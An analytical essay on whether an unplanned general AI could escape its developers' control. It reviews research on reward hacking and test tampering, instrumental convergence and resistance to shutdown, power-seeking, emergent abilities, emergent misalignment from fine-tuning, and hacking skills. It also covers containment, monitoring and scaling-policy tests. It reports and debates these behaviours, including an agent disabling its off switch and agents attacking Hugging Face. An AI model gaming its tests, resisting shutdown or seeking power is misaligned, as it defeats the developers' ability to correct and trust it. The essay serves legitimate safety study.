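Suppose the company in the last example has accidentally created a general intelligence, and its staff still think of it as a coding assistant. They have not yet lost control of it, and would do so only if it acted against their intentions and they could not correct it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about both conditions since the 2000s, mostly with deliberately built systems in mind.

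### How a model could end up with the wrong goal

Goal misspecification happens when developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the model learns to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent meant to water tomatoes. Its designers rewarded it for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

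The coding company has the same problem, because it rewards its model for programs that pass a set of tests. The model can earn that reward by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to drafting laws, where legislators cannot close every loophole and people who would profit from one search hard for it. A more capable model can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

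Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is exactly right, as it did with the agent that ignored the coin. Thorstad cites another agent, trained to open chests with keys. Collecting keys helped it open chests, so it also learned to pursue keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Tests before release do not reliably catch this, because they cover only situations that somebody has thought of. An unplanned ability makes the problem worse, because if nobody knows that the coding model can talk customers out of cancelling, nobody will check what else it might persuade them to do.

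### Why a harmless goal might be dangerous

An agent with a bucket on its head is useless, but it doesn't fight back. The argument that a more capable agent might fight back rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give agents reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can work out that it won't deliver the coffee if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch improves its chances. It could reason this way without fearing death, as long as it understood what could stop it from reaching its goal.

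The reasoning works for almost any other goal too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists other aims that writers have proposed as convergent, including gaining resources, gaining information and protecting the original goal. A machine that wanted to make paperclips would expect fewer of them if someone reprogrammed it to want something else. If almost any goal does lead to these aims, people can predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

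Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised this idea in 2021. In a simplified case, switching an agent off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on lets it choose among nine others. To someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a 9 in 10 chance of preferring to stay on. If staying on keeps n outcomes available, the chance is n ÷ (n + 1). Their theorem covers agents that move through many states and collect rewards along the way. It shows that when one option contains a copy of everything another offers, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the larger option as favour the smaller one.

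### Objections to the idea that AI would seek power

LeCun argues that AI systems would not want to preserve themselves, because people and animals evolved that drive and a machine would have it only if its designers built it in. Russell's robot is a counterexample to part of this argument, since it has a reason to stay on despite having no survival instinct. Its designers could make it safe by giving it a stronger goal of obeying anyone who reaches for the switch. But misspecification and misgeneralisation make it difficult to give the robot the goal they intended.

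Thorstad thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence slide between three claims:

1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue so much of it that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is close to true by definition, but a catastrophe requires the third to be true. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system could likewise have several goals, some of which rule out seizing power.

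He also argues that counting outcomes is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents would tend to prefer it to everything else, which would give designers an easy way to make AI safe. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would recognise that all these states are much the same, but then the number of states would not predict whether it would resist a shutdown either.

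Training also does not pick goals at random, so the share of all possible goals that favour staying switched on is not the chance that a particular model has one of them. That chance could be lower, because developers train models to accept correction, or higher, because they increasingly reward agents for finishing long tasks, which an agent cannot do if someone switches it off.

According to Tarsney, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not think power-seeking is one of them. Thorstad reports one of Gallow's arguments, that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to deal with.

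Tarsney himself finds some truth in the claim about power. He considers an agent with randomly chosen goals, and counts a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that, under several definitions of "wider", the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But many pairs of positions cannot be ranked this way. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable mainly needs the power to prevent the few terrible ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes needs the power to make those more likely. If each position offers only one of these powers, nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

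The prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help it achieve almost any goal. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world full of strong rivals, where grabbing power is risky. Whether a system would turn against its developers therefore depends partly on whether it could succeed.

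Thorstad has a separate reason to doubt that capable models would take instructions to a disastrous extreme. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and replied that its aim would be to save lives. The answer is good evidence that the model understood what people mean by such an instruction, but weaker evidence of how it would act, because a system can understand what people want and still do something else.

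Thorstad's argument is stronger when he writes that no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to the degree that a catastrophe would require. His paper is from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was far more serious than the cases of the bucket and the hoarded keys, but it did not come close to that degree either.

### What changes when nobody planned the system

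All these arguments apply equally to a system its developers expected. An unexpected system poses additional dangers, mostly because precautions cost money and companies take them only when they see a need.

Special containment is one such precaution. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe several ways to limit an agent, such as narrowing what it knows, restricting what it can do, limiting how far ahead it plans and having a more trustworthy AI check its proposals. Each makes the agent less useful, and the coding company would have no reason to accept that for a product it considers harmless. It would probably also give the model internet access, because programmers constantly download other people's code.

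The company will have done some safety training, but only for abilities it knew about. It may have taught the model to refuse requests for viruses, but it won't have taught it how to behave while negotiating with a customer or running a research project, because nobody expected the model to do either. The good behaviour might generalise to these new activities, but nobody at the company has thought to test whether it does.

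Meanwhile, customers have given the model the permissions any coding assistant needs, such as access to their code and perhaps to the accounts where they rent computing power. Neither they nor the company decided to trust a general intelligence with this access. Granting it was sensible when the model lost track of a job after an hour, but the same access is much more dangerous if the model can follow a plan for weeks.

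Thousands of copies of the model may also be at work by the time anyone becomes suspicious. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the staff can stop every copy at once, though this would also halt their customers' work. They can't recall the weights if the company has published them for anyone to download. Copies also share the model's flaws, so a situation that makes one misbehave could affect many others on the same day.

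Finally, it may be nobody's job to respond. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends that AI companies prepare response plans that identify risks in advance, set out the steps to take and assign responsibility for them. The coding company probably has such a plan for power cuts and stolen data. It is less likely to have decided who may switch off its best-selling product at night, on suspicion alone, without asking the chief executive.

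An accidental AGI might also be safer than a planned one in some respects, because its developers would not have set out to give it broad goals or long periods of independence. Many coding assistants finish a task, stop and keep no memory of it, which makes it hard for them to pursue a secret plan. This protection would weaken as customers found the model more useful and gave it longer tasks, a permanent memory and money to spend.

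### Accidents and safety culture

The economist Robin Hanson expects companies to be careful even if no one predicts AGI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that companies usually monitor and test their AIs in great detail, because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their products cause. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the company.

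Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case where monitoring failed. OpenAI researchers were training a model to give helpful, uplifting answers when they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward during a code clean-up. Training then strengthened what they had meant to discourage, and the model produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight before anyone stopped it. The mistake was easy to fix because the model was weak and the result was obvious by morning. A similar mistake that changed a much more capable model more subtly might go unnoticed for longer.

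Competition does not explain all such failures. The space race had largely faded when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl without commercial rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee how all the parts will interact. In one such unforeseen interaction at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a maintenance tag covered an indicator light, so the operators did not see that an important valve was closed.

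Some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control, run dangerous systems for years without a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this largely to safety culture. Staff study near misses, report their own mistakes and plan for failures they have never seen. AI companies could copy these habits, but nobody understands a large neural network nearly as well as engineers understand a nuclear reactor.

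A company with a weak safety culture can also mistake warnings for reassurance. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a company whose chief risk officer wants to delay a new model because the last one helped a hacker get further into a bank than anyone had before. His colleagues reply that the hack failed and the company fixed the problem quickly, so its safeguards must be good enough. The story ends with terrorists misusing a later model, not with a loss of control, but the same reasoning would be just as dangerous if an agent had almost escaped.

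### Losing control by handing it over

Passive loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions to AI, does not require a model to seek power or have the wrong goal, so Thorstad's objections do not apply to it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the handover could reinforce itself. As AI does more work, business moves faster, and people who can't keep up have a reason to delegate still more.

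This process could easily happen with an unrecognised general intelligence. The coding company's customers might let the model take over their planning one year and their hiring the next, each time because the last change had gone well. They could do this without knowing that the model was generally intelligent or agreeing on what to call it.

Hanson (2023), in *AI Risk Again*, argues that people could tolerate losing a good deal of control over AIs. Large organisations are already far more capable than any individual, and their owners mostly keep them under control, though managers take more for themselves than the owners would like. Economists call this extra share agency rents. Hanson thinks people would still have a rich and growing future even if AIs took two or four times as much as managers do. An AI might occasionally seize control of the venture it ran, as managers or generals sometimes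 do, but he thinks the rest of the world would carry on if each venture were a small part of the economy.

Hanson's conclusion depends on there being many separate ventures. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay written in reply, points out that a handful of companies dominate the markets for operating systems, search engines and databases, and expects a few companies to dominate AI too. If most firms used copies of one model, a single flaw could affect them all at once. Owners can also dismiss dishonest managers because courts and police support the owners. That protection would be less secure if courts and police relied on the same model.

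### Barriers outside the company

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. They argue that organisations can keep control by granting AI limited permissions, monitoring how it uses them and building institutions that can absorb failures. The coding model may be able to run a company, but not without access to the company's bank account.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also predicts slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in criminal risk prediction, insurance and child protection. Most systems that make predictions about people in these fields use simple statistical methods that are decades old, largely for safety reasons. This is good evidence that a powerful new model would not be running the courts within a year. It is less reassuring about software development, where companies already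 let agents work with little supervision.

Limited permissions also protect people only if the software enforcing them is secure. A model that is very good at hacking could gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is therefore relevant, although it describes an ability and not a wish to use it. Resilient institutions would still help, such as a bank that can reverse fraudulent payments or a hospital that can work on paper for a week.

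In a 2025 study, RAND researchers examined how hard it would be for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. People are numerous, adaptable and widely spread, so each method would face enormous obstacles. The researchers could not show that AI would be able to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out either. Their result is mainly relevant to extinction, and a system could do great damage and take weeks to stop without coming close to causing that.

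### How many things would have to go wrong

Hanson's best-known objection is that the scenario needs many unlikely things to happen at once. He has in mind a sudden "foom", and *AI Risk Again* sets out what it would require:

- One small venture finds an innovation that makes its system more powerful than the rest of the world economy.
- It keeps everyone else from using the innovation in the meantime.
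- The system can manage its own vast internal coordination problems.
- It is an agent with plans of its own, not a mere tool.
- It seemed well aligned in tests before its rapid growth but is almost completely misaligned afterwards.
- Its owners fail to notice, or notice too late to stop it.

Hanson accepts that this is logically possible but considers it very unlike past experience. Single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy, and even the arrival of farming and industry transformed large regions together. He expects the change to an AI economy to take roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. He has put the chance of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent.

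Critics object to Hanson's reliance on historical trends. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb falling on New York would cause human extinction, people would study what bombs do, not how fast economies have changed in the past. The comparison is fair, but physicists have a reliable theory of bombs. Nobody has one for future AI, so past trends are harder to dismiss in that case.

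The condition about owners who fail to notice is the most relevant to unplanned AGI. Hanson argues that a system's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed its early growth, because it was not superintelligent then. Commenters reply that ordinary ignorance would be enough to explain the failure, since developers had no good measure of what makes a model dangerous and nothing in place to stop a training run that crossed a threshold. They also doubt that software testing is as thorough as he believes. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went undetected for about two years.

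Developers now test for several dangerous abilities, which strengthens Hanson's case, though they can test only for abilities they have thought of. Hanson also reassured readers in 2023 that chatbots were very unlike full agents. Companies have since built agents deliberately, so an AI that acts as a full agent no longer looks unlikely.

The accidental scenario also requires less than a foom, since none of its four steps involves a system that outgrows the world economy. The table gives two sets of made-up probabilities for these steps, for illustration only.

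| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | A sceptic's number | A worried person's number |
|---|---|---|
| General ability arises unplanned | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Developers do not notice in time | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The system acts against their intentions | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nobody can correct it | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | 1.8% | about 18% |

The sceptic reaches a low total without calling any step very unlikely, which is why Hanson's style of argument is persuasive.

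One reply is that the steps are not independent. A careless company is more likely to be surprised by its model, to miss the signs, to train it badly and to have no way of stopping it. If half of all companies match the sceptic's column and half match the worried person's, the average risk is about 9.7 per cent. Averaging the two numbers for each step and multiplying the results (0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.6) gives only about 6.8 per cent. Joe Carlsmith, whose six-step argument for catastrophe Thorstad examines, avoids this error by estimating each step on the assumption that the previous ones have happened. Dependence can also lower the risk, for example if an early scare leads companies to tighten their controls.

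Another reply is that disaster could happen in several ways, so it can still occur if one step fails. If the sceptic accepted a 10 per cent chance that developers who noticed in time would still be unable to correct a system that acted against their intentions, the total would rise by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.8 percentage points, to 2.6 per cent. Gradual delegation would add more, because it does not require the third step.

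The risk also depends on the number of companies. If ten companies each ran the sceptic's 1.8 per cent risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 17 per cent. The true figure could be lower because the companies use similar methods and learn from one another's accidents, so their risks are not independent. Hanson would still want a reason to accept the 1.8 per cent. In his exchange with critics, he complained that they relied on several assumptions that were each unlikely to begin with, and offered little support for them beyond logical possibility.

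## Studies of how abilities appear during training

Hanson wants evidence that the scenario is more than logically possible, and researchers can offer some for its first step. They can train models of different sizes, or stop one training run at many points, and record when each ability appears. The results bear on whether abilities appear suddenly and whether they appear unexpectedly, which are separate questions. A sudden change can be predictable, like a solar eclipse, and a gradual one can go unnoticed until it does damage, like a leak behind a wall. Surprise is the bigger problem for developers, though a sudden change also leaves them less time to react.

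### The dispute over sudden jumps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They gathered results from several families of language models. In many of the tests, a model was given a few worked examples and asked to do the next one. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

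In one of these cases, developers misjudged their own method. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google later beat chance with the same general design by increasing the model's size to 540 billion weights.

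Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in techniques for improving a model's performance. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only once models reached around 100 billion weights. A company that had seen this fail on a small model would have had little reason to expect it to work on a large one.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

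| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A much weaker model, with a 0.40 chance of getting each token right, would get the whole answer right about once in 10,000 tries, so it would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. Scoring only whole answers would therefore show no progress across several model sizes and then a sudden jump, while counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement.

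Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Ability seemed to jump suddenly as model size increased when they marked whole answers, but not when they counted wrong digits. When they set many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the jumps in ability that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of them occurred under two ways of marking. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model ranks the right option first, so on a question with two options, a model that gives the right one a probability of 49 per cent scores zero and a model that gives it 51 per cent scores full marks. When they gave LaMDA partial credit for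 the probability it assigned to the right option, its jumps disappeared too.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that the models' underlying error was already falling at sizes where the score had not yet changed. But they noted that they could not predict from this the size at which the score would rise.

### Why a smooth curve does not settle the matter

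Steady improvement on single steps can still produce a sudden jump in success at whole tasks, which are usually what matters in practice. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. If breaking into a computer takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will succeed about one time in ten, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed about nine times in ten. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, therefore went too far in suggesting that the Stanford paper could put an end to the worry about "emergent capabilities" in the 2023 pause letter.

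An agent could become much more likely to complete a long task without getting better at its first attempt at any step. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, then learns to notice its failures and retry each failed step once. Its chance per step rises to 96 per cent, and its chance of completing all ten rises from 11 to 66 per cent. A developer who measured only first attempts would find no change.

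The smooth curve can still help developers predict a jump in ability. If they know that a task takes ten steps and measure the model's success at each one, they can estimate roughly when it will start to complete the whole task. This requires a list of the steps and a way to score them. Both exist for arithmetic, but nobody has a list of the steps for talking a customer out of cancelling.

### Attempts to predict when abilities appear

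Changing how tasks are scored does not remove every jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rather than by size. When the data and design were kept fixed, models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even if one was much larger. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain threshold, with smooth measures as well as all-or-nothing ones.

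Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well, but Du and colleagues found that they can learn little from models whose loss is above a threshold about which abilities appear below it.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for some jumps in ability. A network needs a minimum number of layers to solve a retrieval puzzle of a given difficulty, and a shallower network cannot solve it however its answers are scored. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage view. The argument is strong for this artificial puzzle, but people who can calculate the minimum can also predict the jump.

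Chance also affects when abilities appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes experiments that trained language models from different random starting weights and tracked four simple abilities, such as copying a string of text and completing a pattern. Each ability appeared abruptly, as the model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to, but the timing depended on the starting weights. When the researchers transplanted the learned attention pattern into an earlier version of the model, the ability appeared sooner, so the delay must have come from learning that pattern. Larger models acquired the abilities sooner and more often. Two training runs with the same recipe could therefore differ in when an ability appears, and a smaller model might never acquire it.

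Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when a model would learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. He trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for a component that lets a model look back at the previous token, which forms before this ability appears. Its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with about 15 per cent of the training still to go before the ability appeared.

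He then looked for cases where his method would fail. In an artificial language where looking back was useful for other reasons, the component also formed in ten models that he had prevented from gaining the ability, so all ten warnings were false. A more elaborate signal avoided these false alarms. Howe worked alone and on very small models, and his method requires knowing in advance which component comes before which ability. Researchers know this for a few simple skills, but not for anything like persuasion or long-term planning.

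*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is a poor way to predict emergent abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. The experiments indicate that the way answers are scored accounts for many of the reported jumps but not all, and that researchers can forecast some of the rest if they already know what to look for.

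### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour that developers were not trying to influence. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment. The word "emergent" has a different sense here, because the behaviour comes from a change in the examples and does not need a larger model.

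The coding company from the earlier sections could conceivably run into this by fine-tuning its assistant on code that nobody had checked for security holes. It would expect sloppy code at worst, but the model might also give harmful advice.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. The model also did worse on a separate test of honesty. Pushing its internal activity towards honesty cut the rate of misaligned answers roughly in half.

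It is still unclear how widespread the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found it in models of different makes and sizes, even when researchers adjusted only a tiny part of the network. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce it in 12 openly available models and found it consistently in only two, and mostly at the largest sizes. They required the effect to recur when they repeated the training from different random starts, which is a stricter test than producing it once.

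Easily overlooked details of the data can affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples cured a misaligned model almost at once, but that the cure largely depended on a difference in answer length. With the lengths equalized, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Measurement is also difficult. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that results can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that some tests cannot distinguish a misaligned model from one that fine-tuning has simply made worse at everything.

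In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad but uneven misbehaviour, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly. It is still unclear why narrow training has such broad effects.

This evidence is more relevant to the third step of the scenario, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions, than to the first. The Llama model could presumably have written bad advice before fine-tuning. The training made it more likely to do so, which is different from making it more intelligent.

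### Hacking skills that nobody trained for

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent example of a model with an ability that its developers say they did not train for. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skills had emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

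Anthropic's claim was qualified with the words "not explicitly". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, dropped the qualifier and stated that the company did not train the model on security-related tasks. The original wording allows for indirect training. Programmers fix security holes as part of ordinary work, so a model that practises repairing code will probably meet some of them, and finding a hole to fix it takes most of the same skills as exploiting it. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to see how much of this practice the model had.

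Even on the cautious reading, this is good evidence for the by-product argument of Ngo and colleagues. Anthropic wanted to make the model better at programming, and it also became much better at hacking. But hacking is closely related to programming, so the case doesn't show much about whether training on code could also make a model very good at, for example, negotiation.

The Mythos case is also weak evidence that abilities appear by surprise. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had been testing the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Two years before Mythos, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when AISI gave it access and instructed it to attack. AISI called this a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. People who followed the tests had reason to expect such an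 advance, though nobody could have predicted its date.

### A steady index and a sudden leap

Progress looks much smoother when researchers combine many tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It rose by about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September and scored 167, the rate since GPT-5 is about 16 points a year.

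This steadiness supports Google DeepMind's assumption that general ability improves without large leaps, but the steady line is only two years old. Models without the new reasoning method had improved by about 6 points a year, and the method more than doubled that pace. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Even on the newer line, Epoch's 90 per cent range for a leading model released in early September 2026 ran from 162 to 171, a spread equal to more than seven months of progress.

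Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the game-like test without instructions, followed a very different pattern in the same period. When the test appeared in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result at 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize soon revised the best launch score to 0.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The spring scores come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by the newsletter writer Alberto, the July scores from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores are from ARC Prize's standard testing, without special settings from the model's maker.

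| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out in the same month and are half a point apart on the index, well within the margin of error. But on ARC-AGI-3, one scored nearly four times as high as the other, a gap that no one could have predicted from the index alone.

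Part of the leap comes from how the test is scored, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. According to The Decoder, ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. An agent that takes four times as many actions as the person scores about 6 per cent on a level, while one that takes twice as many scores 25 per cent and one that takes the same number scores 100 per cent. A steady gain in efficiency would therefore look like a late surge. However, ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend either to work out how a game functions and then play it about as efficiently as a person, or to fail to work it out. If so, the squaring can explain only some of the rise.

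The test set-up also affects scores, as it did for Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning between moves and summarise what had gone before. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3 per cent, against 7.8 per cent in the official test.

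Developers may also have aimed for the rise in scores. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games called Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models. It did well on a game with common rules but worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though he cannot tell from them what data Anthropic used.

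Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, its designers guessed that AI would continue to need more actions than people, even in games it solved. Six months later, to their surprise, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels when it could keep its reasoning. By then the rise had become easier to foresee. Alberto had written in July that anyone who extended the trend would expect AI to master the test by the end of the year.

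### From single abilities to general intelligence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that a claim of emergence assumes that the ability is new and general, that the model is not relying on memorised answers, that simpler models lack the ability, and that nobody could have expected it from the training data and the size of the model. For three-digit addition, researchers can check most of these assumptions in a few days by writing new sums, giving smaller models enough questions to detect a faint ability, and counting wrong digits.

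General intelligence is much harder to study this way, because it is not one task with a right answer. Nobody knows of a component that forms just before it, as Howe did for the ability in his small models. Howe could also train 30 small models to see how much depended on chance, but a company that spends billions on a training run will do it once, and will never learn whether repeating it would have produced different abilities.

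The definition of AGI can also create a jump. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks for all ten abilities, so nine could reach the human level over several years and AGI would still arrive only on the day the tenth caught up. Because this marking is all-or-nothing, the arrival would be sudden only in the sense that Schaeffer and colleagues call a mirage. It might even be easy to foresee, since developers could watch the ability that was furthest behind. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI still struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Such a weakness gives some reassurance, but AI's performance on ARC-AGI-3 had also looked like one in March.

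The more abilities depend on the same few skills, the more of them a single training run could improve at once, including some that the company has no test for. The 2026 experiments on attention patterns linked each simple ability to at least one pattern suited to its task, and Du and colleagues found thresholds only on certain tasks. If larger abilities work the same way, they will appear one by one, and a company that tests widely will see a model become general in stages. However, general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made Mythos better at hacking without separate training, which suggests that larger abilities can improve together.

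## Tests of what developers can detect and how models behave

A new ability is less dangerous if the developers find it before anyone relies on the model. The leading companies look for such abilities by setting thresholds in advance, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and they plan the precautions they will take once a model reaches one. Researchers also test whether models deceive people, resist being switched off or copy themselves. The results are evidence about whether a system would act against its developers' intentions and whether they could then correct it.

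### Anthropic's rule of 2023

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to do much harm with them. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model needed precautions that the company did not have ready.

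Tests take time and a model keeps improving between them, so it could pass a threshold before anyone checks. To reduce this risk, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. For example, a new method that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles the effective compute. Anthropic also planned to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the level it was worried about, aiming for a safety margin of six times the effective compute.

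Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Tests with a sixfold safety margin would give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing and doesn't test it again until 396. The second round of tests gives the warning while the model is still well short of 600. Training could continue while the staff finish testing, as long as effective compute grows by no more than about half.

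How long the sixfold margin lasts depends on the speed of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example baseline in which computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, the margin would last almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months. The company would still test at the right points in training, but it would have half as long to prepare its precautions.

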